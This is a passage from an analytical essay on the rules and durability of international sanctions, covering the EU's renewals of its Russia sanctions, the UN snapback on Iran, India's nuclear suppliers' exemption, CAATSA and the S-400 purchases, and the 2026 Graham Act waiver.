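Alignment may also affect the rules. A government that has to punish a friend has reason to write a short expiry date or an easy waiver, because it already expects to relent. The sanction will then be short and its rules loose, but the target's strategic value will have caused both. In *Ending Economic Coercion*, Krustev and Morgan (2011) argue that bargaining between sender and target cannot account for very long sanctions, and that changes of ruling coalition cannot account for very short ones. A fair test of the rules' effect would need two senders with similar interests and different rules, or one sanction whose rules changed while the dispute stayed the same.

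### EU sanctions on Russia end unless everyone renews them

The European Union first imposed economic sanctions on Russia in 2014 over its actions in Ukraine, and expanded them greatly after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. They restrict trade, finance, energy and dual-use technology. They expire on a fixed date unless the member states renew them, and any member can block renewal by voting against it. Until 2026 the members renewed them every six months.

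On paper this arrangement is very fragile. If each of 27 governments independently had a 1 percent chance of blocking any given renewal, the renewal would pass with a probability of 0.99^27, or about 76 percent. The chance of passing all six renewals over three years would be about 20 percent. Yet the economic sanctions survived about twenty renewals, which would happen less than once in 200 tries if the 1 percent figure were right. Governments must have been very reluctant to use their power to end the sanctions.

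The Kyiv Independent reports that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, repeatedly threatened to delay or block renewals to win concessions from other governments. After he left office, all 27 EU leaders agreed on 18 June 2026 to renew the economic sanctions for 12 months instead of six, according to Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026). The formal decision by the Council of the EU (2026), the body of national ministers, keeps them in force until 31 July 2027.

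The travel bans and asset freezes on individuals were harder to renew. They fall under a separate decision, which also needed renewal every six months. In early September 2026 Slovakia opposed extending them for 12 months, as Machová (2026) reported in *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko*. A day before the deadline, the member states extended the measures by seven days, according to ČTK's *EÚ predĺžila sankcie proti ruským občanom o sedem dní* (2026). France and Luxembourg wanted two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, removed from the list, and Latvia strongly objected. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) describes the deal ambassadors reached on 22 September, in which the two men came off the list and, in return, the measures would run for 36 months.

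Removing the two men was a small concession in number, since the list still covers more than 3,000 people and organisations until 22 September 2029. Latvia and Estonia abstained, and the three Baltic states put both men back under national sanctions, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026). A national listing applies only in the country that makes it, so these listings restore a small part of the joint sanction's effect.

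The new interval may matter more than the two names. If each member still has a 1 percent chance of vetoing a renewal, the measures have a 76 percent chance of lasting three years with a single renewal, against 20 percent with six. The longer interval also lets any one member keep the individual sanctions in place until September 2029, because dropping them earlier requires every member to agree. That is useful if Russia continues the war, but if Russia made peace in 2027, one hostile government could delay the relief that the others had promised.

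### UN sanctions on Iran returned because nobody could stop them

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions in exchange, but it contained a snapback, a rule that lifted sanctions would return unless states agreed to keep them off. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under the snapback a veto could only prevent the Council from continuing the relief.

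A party to the deal could start the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Britain's representative stressed that the Council did not have to agree that the complaint was true. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions came back into force.

France, Britain and Germany triggered the process in late August 2025. France argued that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits and had restricted inspections since 2019. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions off. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions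 Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against, and abstentions by Guyana and South Korea. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions took effect again the next evening, New York time.

No permanent member had to use its veto, because the relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed. The snapback still decided the outcome. Under the ordinary rule, the nine governments that voted against relief would have had exactly enough votes to impose sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. The European governments would have lost the power to trigger the snapback three weeks later, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

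Russia and China refused to accept the result. Russia's representative said there were no legal, political or procedural reasons for using the snapback, and called the three European states "chronic violators" of the resolution. China blamed the United States for leaving the deal in 2018. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that Russia now maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, and that this took the whole Iranian nuclear question off the Council's agenda. If that were right, there would be no UN sanctions on Iran to enforce.

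The resolution's drafters had reversed the usual rule for the sanctions but not for the monitoring. The snapback revived a committee and authorised a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council can appoint experts only by consensus. The secretary-general proposed members and the Council never approved them, so for a year the panel had no members. In September 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) described a renewed effort to get the committee working, a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had voted to refer Iran to the Council.

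The panel's mandate also needed renewal every year. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending it for twelve months. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the proposal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The American deputy ambassador accused Russia and China of wanting to hide their own dealings with Iran. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Russia had used its veto to end UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in March 2024.

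The sanctions themselves remain in force. According to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), they freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Enforcement depends on national governments. On the day of the veto, the United States imposed its own penalties on two companies it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions through digital currencies. France said it would study how to ensure enforcement. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN made up of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one formed after the veto over North Korea. Such a team could publish its findings, but Russia and China would be unlikely to accept them.

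It is too early to judge whether the restored sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour. Iran's nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, before the snapback, and the war of 2026 has affected Iran's trade and diplomacy far more than a UN resolution could. Inspectors have not been able to verify the state of Iran's enriched uranium since the 2025 strikes. The table therefore compares only how the two rules affected the sanctions.

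| | EU sanctions on Russia | UN sanctions on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Result if senders cannot agree | The sanctions lapse | The sanctions return |
| Who can bring that about | Any one of 27 members | One party to the 2015 deal, if the Council does not adopt a resolution continuing the relief |
| How reluctant states responded | They bargained for concessions before renewing | They denied that the sanctions existed and blocked monitoring |
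| Position in late 2026 | In force, with longer intervals between renewals | In force in law, without UN monitoring |

The sanctions continued in both cases, although the default rules were opposites. The states that wanted to punish Russia had to keep making small concessions to hold everyone together, while those that wanted to punish Iran did not, so Russia and China gained no reason to cooperate.

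### Whether a legislature can simply rewrite the rules

A legislature can replace a strict rule it has written, so the rules may only reflect what politicians wanted at the time. For example, the law behind the penalties on India and Pakistan had no waiver, and Congress changed it within months. Those who think the rules matter reply that rewriting a law takes time and happens in public, which gives supporters of the penalty a chance to defend it.

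The dates from 1998 to 2001 allow a rough test of this view. Only 17 days after Congress allowed it, Clinton announced that he would waive civilian penalties, so the lack of waiver authority had evidently kept those penalties in place. But the ban on arms sales continued for 698 days after Brownback II made it waivable, because two administrations chose to keep it. The law can account for at most the first 530 of the ban's 1,228 days.

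Delay was also easier to obtain than public opposition. After Glenn's filibuster threat kept a broad waiver out of the wheat bill, the waiver's supporters needed 99 more days to get much the same power into law. The delay gave the penalty real but brief protection. Publicity protected it less, since no senator voted in public to defend a measure that hurt American farmers.

International rules are harder to rewrite than national laws. The UN sanctions on Iran can end only through a new resolution that the United States, Britain and France all allow to pass. Even if each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing in a given year, all three would agree only one year in eight. Russia and China cannot change the rule, so they deny that it applies, which, unlike passing an act of Congress, requires no majority or waiting period. A government can likewise leave its own law in place but not enforce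 it, as the United States did with the 1998 ban on bank loans to India and Pakistan.

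## Whether exempting one state weakens the rule for others

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 member governments control most of the world's exports of nuclear fuel and equipment, agreed to allow sales to India. India still had nuclear weapons more than ten years after its 1998 tests. The waivers the United States issued from 1998 to 2001 had lifted only its own penalties, whereas this decision exempted India from a rule that the whole group applied to nearly every country.

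The three views imply different effects on the rule. If strategic value alone decides how states are treated, the exemption only confirmed what other governments already assumed and need not have weakened the rule. Similarly, in Stone's account, leniency towards Russia did not stop the IMF from punishing smaller borrowers. If penalties work mainly as threats, the exemption should have weakened the rule, because it reduced the penalty that other governments expected for getting a bomb. If the wording of the rules matters most, the effect depends on whether the exemption named one country or set conditions that others could meet, and on who could withdraw it.

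### The group and its rule

India's 1974 nuclear test broke promises to Canada and the United States, which had supplied its programme for peaceful purposes only. The United States then brought the main suppliers together to agree on export guidelines, according to Marvin Miller and Scheinman in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*. These early guidelines required international inspection of the goods sold, but a buyer could keep its other nuclear sites closed. In 1978 Congress went further and made American nuclear sales conditional on inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material, which ended nuclear cooperation with India.

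In 1992 the group adopted the same condition, known as full-scope safeguards, for every country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors, so it could not buy from the group's members. Strictly speaking, the rule was a standing export control rather than a sanction, since it also shut out Israel and Pakistan. But the group was formed in response to India's test, and Indian leaders saw the rule as a punishment.

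The group is not based on a treaty. Its members apply the guidelines through their own laws and change them only by consensus, so any one of the 45 governments could have blocked India's exemption in 2008. The rule was already weakening by then. Russia was building two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India under a 1988 agreement that it said predated the rule, and in 2001 it shipped fuel to another Indian plant over the objections of nearly every other member.

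### How the exemption passed

President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced on 18 July 2005 that the United States would work towards full civil nuclear trade with India. This required changes to American law and to the group's guidelines. In December 2006 Congress passed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, which let the president waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act for India after determining that seven conditions had been met. Most were steps by India, such as a credible plan to separate its civil and military sites. The last was a consensus decision by the group to permit sales. The waiver covered India's conduct, including its tests, only up to the day of the announcement.

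Congress was unusually open, for a statute, about the strategic reasons India qualified. It wrote that a nuclear agreement with a country outside the NPT served American interests if, among other things, the country was a democracy with a foreign policy "congruent to that of the United States". It also made it American policy to seek India's help in isolating Iran and, if necessary, sanctioning it.

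The suppliers first considered an American draft in August 2008 and did not agree on it. Members proposed more than 50 amendments, the Carnegie Endowment (2008) reported. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, they wanted to end trade if India held another nuclear test and to ban sales to India of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions.

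Each of the six could in theory have vetoed the exemption, but a veto is hard to use alone, and the opposing governments gave way one after another. According to Mainstream Weekly, an Indian magazine, the Netherlands and Norway gave way on 5 September and Switzerland in the early hours of the 6th, followed by Japan, then China, and finally Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, had been telephoning foreign officials throughout. Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, before the final day, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from that day's meeting, according to the Pacific Forum (2019). By staying away, China could let the exemption pass without voting for it or being seen to block it.

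The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members exchanged views and adopted the text by consensus. Diplomats gave Reuters a different account. One described "complete silence" when the decision came and said many had felt pressured by the Americans.

On 5 September, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated India's existing commitments to keep its moratorium on testing and negotiate wider inspections of its civil sites. A European diplomat nonetheless told Varadarajan (2008), reporting for The Hindu, that the statement was the turning point. Hold-outs who could not get conditions written into the decision could at least cite India's promises.

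The final text appears in *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, a circular of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It lists India's commitments, including the moratorium and a pledge not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, and states that the new policy is "based on" them. Members may then sell India reactors, fuel and related equipment for civil sites under inspection. The text does not end the trade if India tests a nuclear weapon. A worried member can call a meeting, where the group again decides by consensus.

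The consensus rule that let any one government block India's exemption until 2008 now lets any one government block its withdrawal. New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland issued similar statements, but these do not bind other governments.

Congress followed quickly. Bush submitted the US–India agreement on 10 September. The House approved it by 298 to 117 on 27 September and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October, after waiving the 30-day wait required by law. The Hyde Act had also required India to file a declaration of its civil sites with the IAEA. Bush certified that India had done so, but an IAEA spokesperson wrote on 18 September that it had "not yet". Congress worded its approval to get around the problem. It set aside two years of careful conditions in about three weeks, which suggests that good drafting does not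 ensure that rules hold when a government wants a partner.

### What other suppliers did

China was the first to benefit from the more permissive climate after the exemption. In October 2008, six weeks later, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would help build two more reactors at Chashma, where it had already built one and was building another. China had accepted the full-safeguards rule when it joined the suppliers' group in 2004, and Pakistan did not meet that rule. China never asked for an exemption. It said that an agreement made before it joined covered the sale, much as Russia had argued over Kudankulam.

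The two Chashma reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. China then built two far larger ones near Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024. The IAEA inspects all of these, as it does India's imported reactors.

It is hard to say how much of this the Indian exemption caused. China had been Pakistan's supplier since the early 1990s, Pakistan wanted more power stations, and there was already a Russian example to follow. If I ignored these factors, my reading of the dates would be too generous to the critics.

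However, the exemption weakened the case against the sale. American officials objected that the new Chashma reactors broke the group's rules, but the United States had just spent three years getting an exception for a partner of its own. Rival suppliers can follow such a precedent more easily than would-be violators can, because a supplier does not need other states to forgive it.

### Who asked for the same treatment

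Pakistan asked the United States for a similar agreement and did not get one. Its record made the request easy to refuse. Some years before 2008, Miller and Scheinman had described reports that Pakistan had passed enrichment technology to North Korea. In 2007 Israel proposed general criteria that would have opened trade to some states outside the NPT, but the group did not take up the proposal. By late 2026 India was still the only country with an exemption.

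India also wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group decides by consensus, so membership would give India a veto over any attempt to punish it. President Barack Obama backed its membership in November 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India and Pakistan both applied in May 2016. China objected to admitting a state outside the NPT, and the group reached no decision. Ten years later India was still collecting endorsements, most recently from Slovakia, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

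The group even tightened one rule in 2011, when it limited sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to parties to the NPT, which India has not joined. In 2008, American officials had used the prospect of this rule to persuade other members not to write a ban on such sales into India's exemption.

India's exemption was a less attractive precedent than it looks for governments that might want a bomb. In the invented example used earlier for the deterrence argument, a dependent state gained 6 from a bomb and lost 10 under sanctions, so it would go ahead if it put its chance of an exemption above 40 percent. India's case might raise a large, friendly democracy's estimate above 40 percent, but it is very little evidence of a small state's chances. Even the large state would have to account for the delay, since India's exemption came 34 years after its first test. An NPT member would also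 have to break or leave the treaty first, which India never had to do.

### What India did with the exemption

Supporters of the exemption point to India's conduct. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, running or under construction, under permanent inspection. Its safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009, and inspectors gained wider rights in 2014. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since May 1998. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the exemption a recognition of India's "impeccable" record on nonproliferation.

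The inspections are a real but limited gain, because the eight remaining reactors and the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. India's moratorium on nuclear testing is weaker evidence that the exemption helped, because India had already kept it for ten years beforehand, and Pakistan has kept its own for just as long without an exemption.

Critics feared that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in January 2025, while Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170. Both arsenals nearly tripled, although only India could import fuel freely, so the exemption was probably not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan builds partly in response to India.

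The trade expected to follow the exemption has been lopsided. France's Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium by 2012, and Russia has been building four more reactors at Kudankulam since 2017. Australia agreed to sell uranium only in July 2026, twelve years after signing a nuclear agreement with India (Dutta 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). American companies have built no reactors in India since the exemption, although India's foreign secretary wrote in September 2008 that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors from them.

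The obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that made reactor suppliers, as well as operators, liable for accidents. India repealed it in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which opens nuclear power to private companies. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026) describes a cap on suppliers' liability meant to bring back General Electric, Westinghouse and the French company EDF. Draft rules of 14 August 2026 would license a foreign design only if its home regulator had approved it and a reactor of that design was already running, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). The reform is not settled, since India's Supreme Court has asked the government whether judges may still award victims more than the cap allows, as Sam reported in *Parliament’s Liability Cap Does Not Bar Courts From Granting Fair Compensation*.

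American rules moved in the same direction. In January 2025, 26 years and eight months after India's 1998 nuclear tests, the Commerce Department took three Indian nuclear bodies off its Entity List, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the main laboratory behind India's weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) gives energy cooperation as the reason. The same notice added eleven Chinese organisations to the list, ten of them for AI research that helped China's military. In December 2025 Congress classed India as an "ally or partner nation" for nuclear exports, alongside the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *International nuclear energy*, also sets up regular talks on India's liability rules.

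### Which predictions of 2008 came true

| Expectation in 2008 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| India's isolation from nuclear trade would end (Singh) | True for fuel and Russian reactors, but India cannot buy enrichment technology and is not a member of the group |
| American companies would sell India reactors (Indian and American governments) | None built |
| Suppliers would bar enrichment sales to states outside the NPT (American officials) | True since 2011 |
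| The missing Hyde Act conditions might cause trouble in Congress (Carnegie Endowment) | Congress approved the agreement within a month |
| India and its suppliers would clash over the consequences of a new test (Arms Control Wonk (2008)) | Unknown, as India has not tested |
| The exemption would do harm "for decades to come" (Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008)) | Partly true |

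The last of these matters most for the rule and is the hardest to judge. The rule did not collapse, since no further exemptions followed and no state began a nuclear programme in the expectation of one. The narrower harm was that the full-safeguards rule now binds states without a powerful patron, while India has a formal exemption and Pakistan has a supplier that ignores the rule. Miller and Scheinman had argued that American opposition to a bomb always depended mainly on whether its owner was friendly. The exemption made that practice part of the rules, and China's sales showed that a rival of the United States could also favour its friends.

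The clause on a new Indian nuclear test remains the weakest part of the bargain. American law would stop American sales unless the president intervened, but American companies have sold India no reactors since the exemption, so a halt would do India little harm. Russia would lose the most of any supplier, and it could block a joint decision on its own. The Hyde Act made it American policy to press other suppliers to stop when the United States stops, but the United States would have to persuade Russia while it is building four reactors in India.

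## Whether partners hold together when they need the target or its customers

The governments that opposed India's nuclear exemption in 2008 gave way within about a day of one another, each leaving the rest more isolated. Joint sanctions can unravel similarly. When one sender defects, the target recovers some of its trade and faces less pressure. The remaining senders still lose as much business as before, and may lose more because a competitor can now take over the market they gave up.

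### An invented example with five senders

Suppose five sender states, A to E, each supply a tenth of a target's imports, and all five stop selling. Each gains 2 units a year from taking part for every sender still in the group, because sanctions hurt the target more when more states take part. By taking part, A loses 3 units, B 5, C 7, D 9 and E 9. With five senders, each gains 10 units, so all of them stay. Then a war breaks out near E. E now needs the target's help, so its loss from taking part rises to 11 units.

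| Senders still taking part | Gain to each | Sender with the highest cost | Its cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | E | 11 | E leaves |
| 4 | 8 | D | 9 | D leaves |
| 3 | 6 | C | 7 | C leaves |
| 2 | 4 | B | 5 | B leaves |
| 1 | 2 | A | 3 | A leaves |

The whole sanction collapsed even though only E's circumstances changed. The example also understates the temptation to leave, because it assumes that a state that leaves gets nothing. In practice, that state still benefits from whatever pressure the others keep up.

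An institution can stop the collapse. Suppose the five belong to an organisation, and a member that breaks a joint decision loses 2 units in its other dealings there. E now stays, because its cost of 11 is less than its gain of 10 plus the 2 units it would lose by leaving. If E's cost had risen to 13, E would have left but the others would have stayed. D, for example, would have stayed because its cost of 9 is less than its gain of 8 plus the same 2 units.

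Side payments also work. In this example, A is 7 units better off with the sanction than without it, so it could pay E 2 units and still come out ahead. But governments don't know each other's costs, so once E has been paid, D has a reason to claim that its own cost has also risen to 11. Hungary sought such payments by repeatedly threatening to block the renewal of European sanctions on Russia.

A state that never joined the sanctions can weaken them as much as one that leaves. If an outsider replaces half of the lost trade, each participating sender might add only 1 unit to every sender's gain, instead of 2. Five senders would then gain only 5 units each, so C, D and E would leave even without a war, and A and B would follow.

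The sanctions on India after 1998 did not collapse this fast. Canada and Japan kept punishing India for years after the United States eased most of its civilian penalties. This is consistent with the example, in which a sender whose cost is below 2 units will go on punishing alone. Canada, for instance, sold India very little. Unravelling is mainly a danger when the remaining senders also face high costs.

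### What studies of joint sanctions found

For decades most researchers worked from one collection of cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Lisa Martin used about a hundred of its cases in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) to study why other states join a sanction. She found more cooperation when the leading sender accepted heavy costs itself, which made its commitment believable, and when an international institution called on its members to act.

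One of Martin's case studies is the European Community's ban on imports from Argentina, imposed after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in April 1982. The ban initially ran for a month. Italy and Ireland then dropped out, but the other members renewed it. Martin argues that Britain kept them in partly by making concessions in Community disputes over farm prices and the budget. Such bargains are easier in an institution that handles many subjects, so in practice it may be hard to separate the institution's effect from that of the concessions.

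In the same collection of cases, sanctions with more international cooperation had succeeded less often than those with little. Daniel Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), tested two explanations. A large coalition might bargain badly because its members want different things from the target, or it might reach an agreement and then fail to enforce it as members resume trading. His evidence favoured the second. Cooperation without the support of an international organisation did not help and could be worse than acting alone, because the target saw the coalition breaking up and waited. Coalitions with that support were much more likely to hold together.

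In *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009), Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan retested the earlier finding that unilateral sanctions succeed more often than multilateral ones. They found the opposite in a newer dataset of 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, which includes threatened as well as imposed sanctions.

The two results conflict, probably in large part because they draw on different cases. The older collection leans towards prominent disputes, in which senders seek partners because the target is stubborn. It may also leave out coalitions whose threats worked at once. Miller found the same selection effect in nuclear sanctions. So the claim that larger coalitions do worse looks weak as a general rule. Drezner's narrower point, that ad hoc coalitions tend to fail through backsliding, doesn't depend on that claim.

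Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) examines which countries outside the coalition replaced the trade that targets lost to American sanctions from 1950 into the early 2000s. Some rivals of the United States helped targets, usually with aid, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. But much of the replacement trade came from countries that already did business with the target, and American allies were more likely than others to profit from it. Early argues that allies have little to fear because the United States needs them and so hesitates to punish their firms.

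Martin and Early describe different allies, or the same allies under different conditions. When a government that belongs to a common institution and voted for the sanctions abandons them, it hurts the coalition and faces consequences that an ally that never joined does not. Secondary sanctions are meant to penalize allies that never joined for trading with the target, but they require the sender to punish a country it needs even more than the original target.

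### Turkey, India and China buy Russian missiles

The United States tried this with buyers of Russian weapons. In August 2017 Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) with only five votes against. Section 231 requires the president to penalise anyone who makes a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. Three countries soon made such purchases, each buying the S-400 air-defence missile system.

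| Buyer | Purchase | First S-400 deliveries | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Su-35 fighters and S-400s | 2018 | Sanctions on the military's purchasing department and its head, 20 September 2018 |
| Turkey | S-400s, about $2.5 billion, agreed in 2017 | 12 July 2019 | Removal from the F-35 fighter programme, 17 July 2019; CAATSA sanctions, 14 December 2020 |
| India | S-400s, about $5.4 billion, signed on 5 October 2018 | Late 2021 | No CAATSA sanctions |

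Treaty allies do not always get the gentlest treatment. The United States sanctioned Turkey, a NATO member that hosts American forces, although it waited until 521 days after the first delivery. By then both houses of Congress had passed a defence bill that would have forced President Donald Trump to act within 30 days. The sanctions cut off export licences and large loans to the Turkish government's arms-buying agency and penalised four of its officials, but did not target the rest of the economy.

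India signed its contract after the law took effect, knowing the penalty. Two months before the signing, Congress had loosened the waiver so that a president could excuse a buyer if the purchase would not endanger an American alliance or expose American weapons, and if the buyer was reducing its Russian arsenal or cooperating with the United States on other security matters. India fit these conditions fairly well, while Turkey met almost none of them, since American officials believed that an S-400 operating beside Turkish F-35s would help Russia learn to detect the fighter. Neither Trump nor Joe Biden needed the waiver for India, because neither ever determined that it had made a significant purchase.

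Strategic value explains part of the contrast, because American officials wanted India as a counterweight to China. But Turkey had strategic value too, and the threat to the F-35 gave the United States a separate military reason to act. China also fits this explanation poorly. Li Shangfu, the official sanctioned in 2018, became China's defence minister in 2023. China refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions stood, but the United States kept them. A penalty can evidently survive some damage to diplomacy if it targets one man and hardly any American company loses money.

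### The coalition against Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the largest test of a sanctions coalition so far. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Switzerland all imposed sanctions, and Singapore adopted a smaller set. China, India, Turkey, Brazil, South Africa and the Gulf monarchies did not join.

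Countries outside the coalition replaced much of the trade Russia lost. Trade between Russia and China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. Russia supplied about 2 percent of India's crude oil imports before the invasion and more than a third by 2023. Turkey also bought more Russian oil, and traders moved their business from Geneva to Dubai. Early's pattern fits Turkey, a treaty ally of the United States, and to some extent India and the United Arab Emirates, which are American partners. It fits China, the largest replacement market, only in that China already traded heavily with Russia.

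The countries that imposed sanctions on Russia partly wanted India to keep buying its oil. From December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel. They wanted to cut Russia's revenue while keeping its oil on the market, because losing that supply would have raised prices for everyone. American officials said publicly that they were content for India to buy at the lower price. A sender that has encouraged a purchase will find it hard to punish the buyer later.

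Europe and the United States began to drift apart in 2025. The European Union and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 that September, and the United States did not follow. On 22 October, however, the United States went further than its partners by freezing the American assets of Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and of more than two dozen subsidiaries, as International Trade Insights' *Executive Order 14024* describes. The positions reversed in 2026, when the European Union was lengthening the intervals between its renewal votes and the United States was looking for Russian fuel.

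### A law with 100 percent duties and a waiver after four weeks

The United States had already tried to penalize India for buying Russian oil. In August 2025 Trump put an extra 25 percent duty on Indian goods but not on Chinese goods, although China bought more Russian oil. He dropped the duty about six months later, in February 2026, as part of a trade framework that also cut the general duty on Indian goods from 25 to 18 percent, according to IANS's *Trump waives Russia oil tariffs under Graham Act, bringing relief to India* (2026).

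Congress then wrote a penalty into law. The late senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had long led the effort with little success. In July 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) declared the administration's support for the bill, which by then had 62 cosponsors. Roll Call's *Long-stalled Russia sanctions bill passed by Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate passed it on 7 August after rejecting an amendment to remove the duties. Trump signed it on 18 September.

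The act set up two kinds of duty, both due within 30 days. Goods from Russia would face a rate of up to 500 percent. Goods from two groups of third countries would face up to 100 percent: the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or gas, if they went on buying, and the five countries that did most to help Russia evade oil sanctions. The second kind is a secondary sanction in the form of a tariff, which would cost both American importers and foreign sellers money.

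The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) found that the act's wording left considerable leeway. The act set no minimum rate for the first duties, so the president could have started low. The US Trade Representative would redraw the list of top importers every 180 days. A country could escape the duty for buying gas if it took less than 15 percent of Russia's gas exports and had taken "significant steps" to cut its purchases, which the act did not define. Congress also let the president waive the duties, and nearly all of the act would lapse after five years.

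Trump used that power before the deadline. On 16 October, 28 days after the act became law, he signed the executive order *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (White House, 2026). It raised the duties to the maximum, 500 percent for Russia and 100 percent for the third countries, with the penalty for buying oil and gas applying to new purchases from 18 October. Section 4 waived all of these duties. IANS, which quotes the order at length, notes that it names no country, but India and China are among the biggest buyers of Russian oil and were the obvious beneficiaries.

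Besides tariffs, the waiver covered most of the act's sanctions on foreign persons, including those on Russian leaders, large Russian banks and state-owned companies, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. Sanctions under earlier executive orders stayed in place. The waiver has no end date. The day before the waiver, Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Jim Costa, a Democrat, wrote to Trump asking him to keep any waiver small and temporary, and to grant it only in return for a measurable fall in support for the Russian war effort, IANS reports.

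On the dates used for erosion, the punishment interval was zero, because the document that started the measures also gave the first relief and ended most of them. Trump had a waiver from the first day, and the act required him only to certify that using it served the national interest, whereas in 1998 Clinton had to wait 161 days for Congress to give him one.

### The reasons for the waiver

Trump sent Congress the certification and a report explaining it, but published neither. The public reasons came from his officials and are not very consistent with one another.

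*Trump's Russia waiver draws instant bipartisan backlash* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that enforcing the sanctions now would impede talks on a peace agreement between Ukraine and Russia, and that the president could still use the powers later. This might explain sparing Russian leaders and banks. It explains less well why the buyers of Russian oil got relief, since a threat to Russia's main customers would have been useful in the talks.

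Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason that concerned India, which he said had voluntarily diversified its energy supply but could not change direction in a single day (Hindustan Times, *‘India diversified imports, but hard to pivot in one day’*, 2026). But India had 30 days from the signing and more than two months from the Senate vote. If short notice was the problem, a low initial rate or a waiver of a few months would have solved it.

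*Trump waives sanctions on Russian oil, relief for India* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, had raised the act with the United States in September and pointed out that trouble with oil supplies from the Middle East had made India more reliant on Russian crude. The two governments were also close to finishing the first part of a trade agreement. The order passed the waiver power to Rubio, who was due in Mumbai for talks with Jaishankar four days later.

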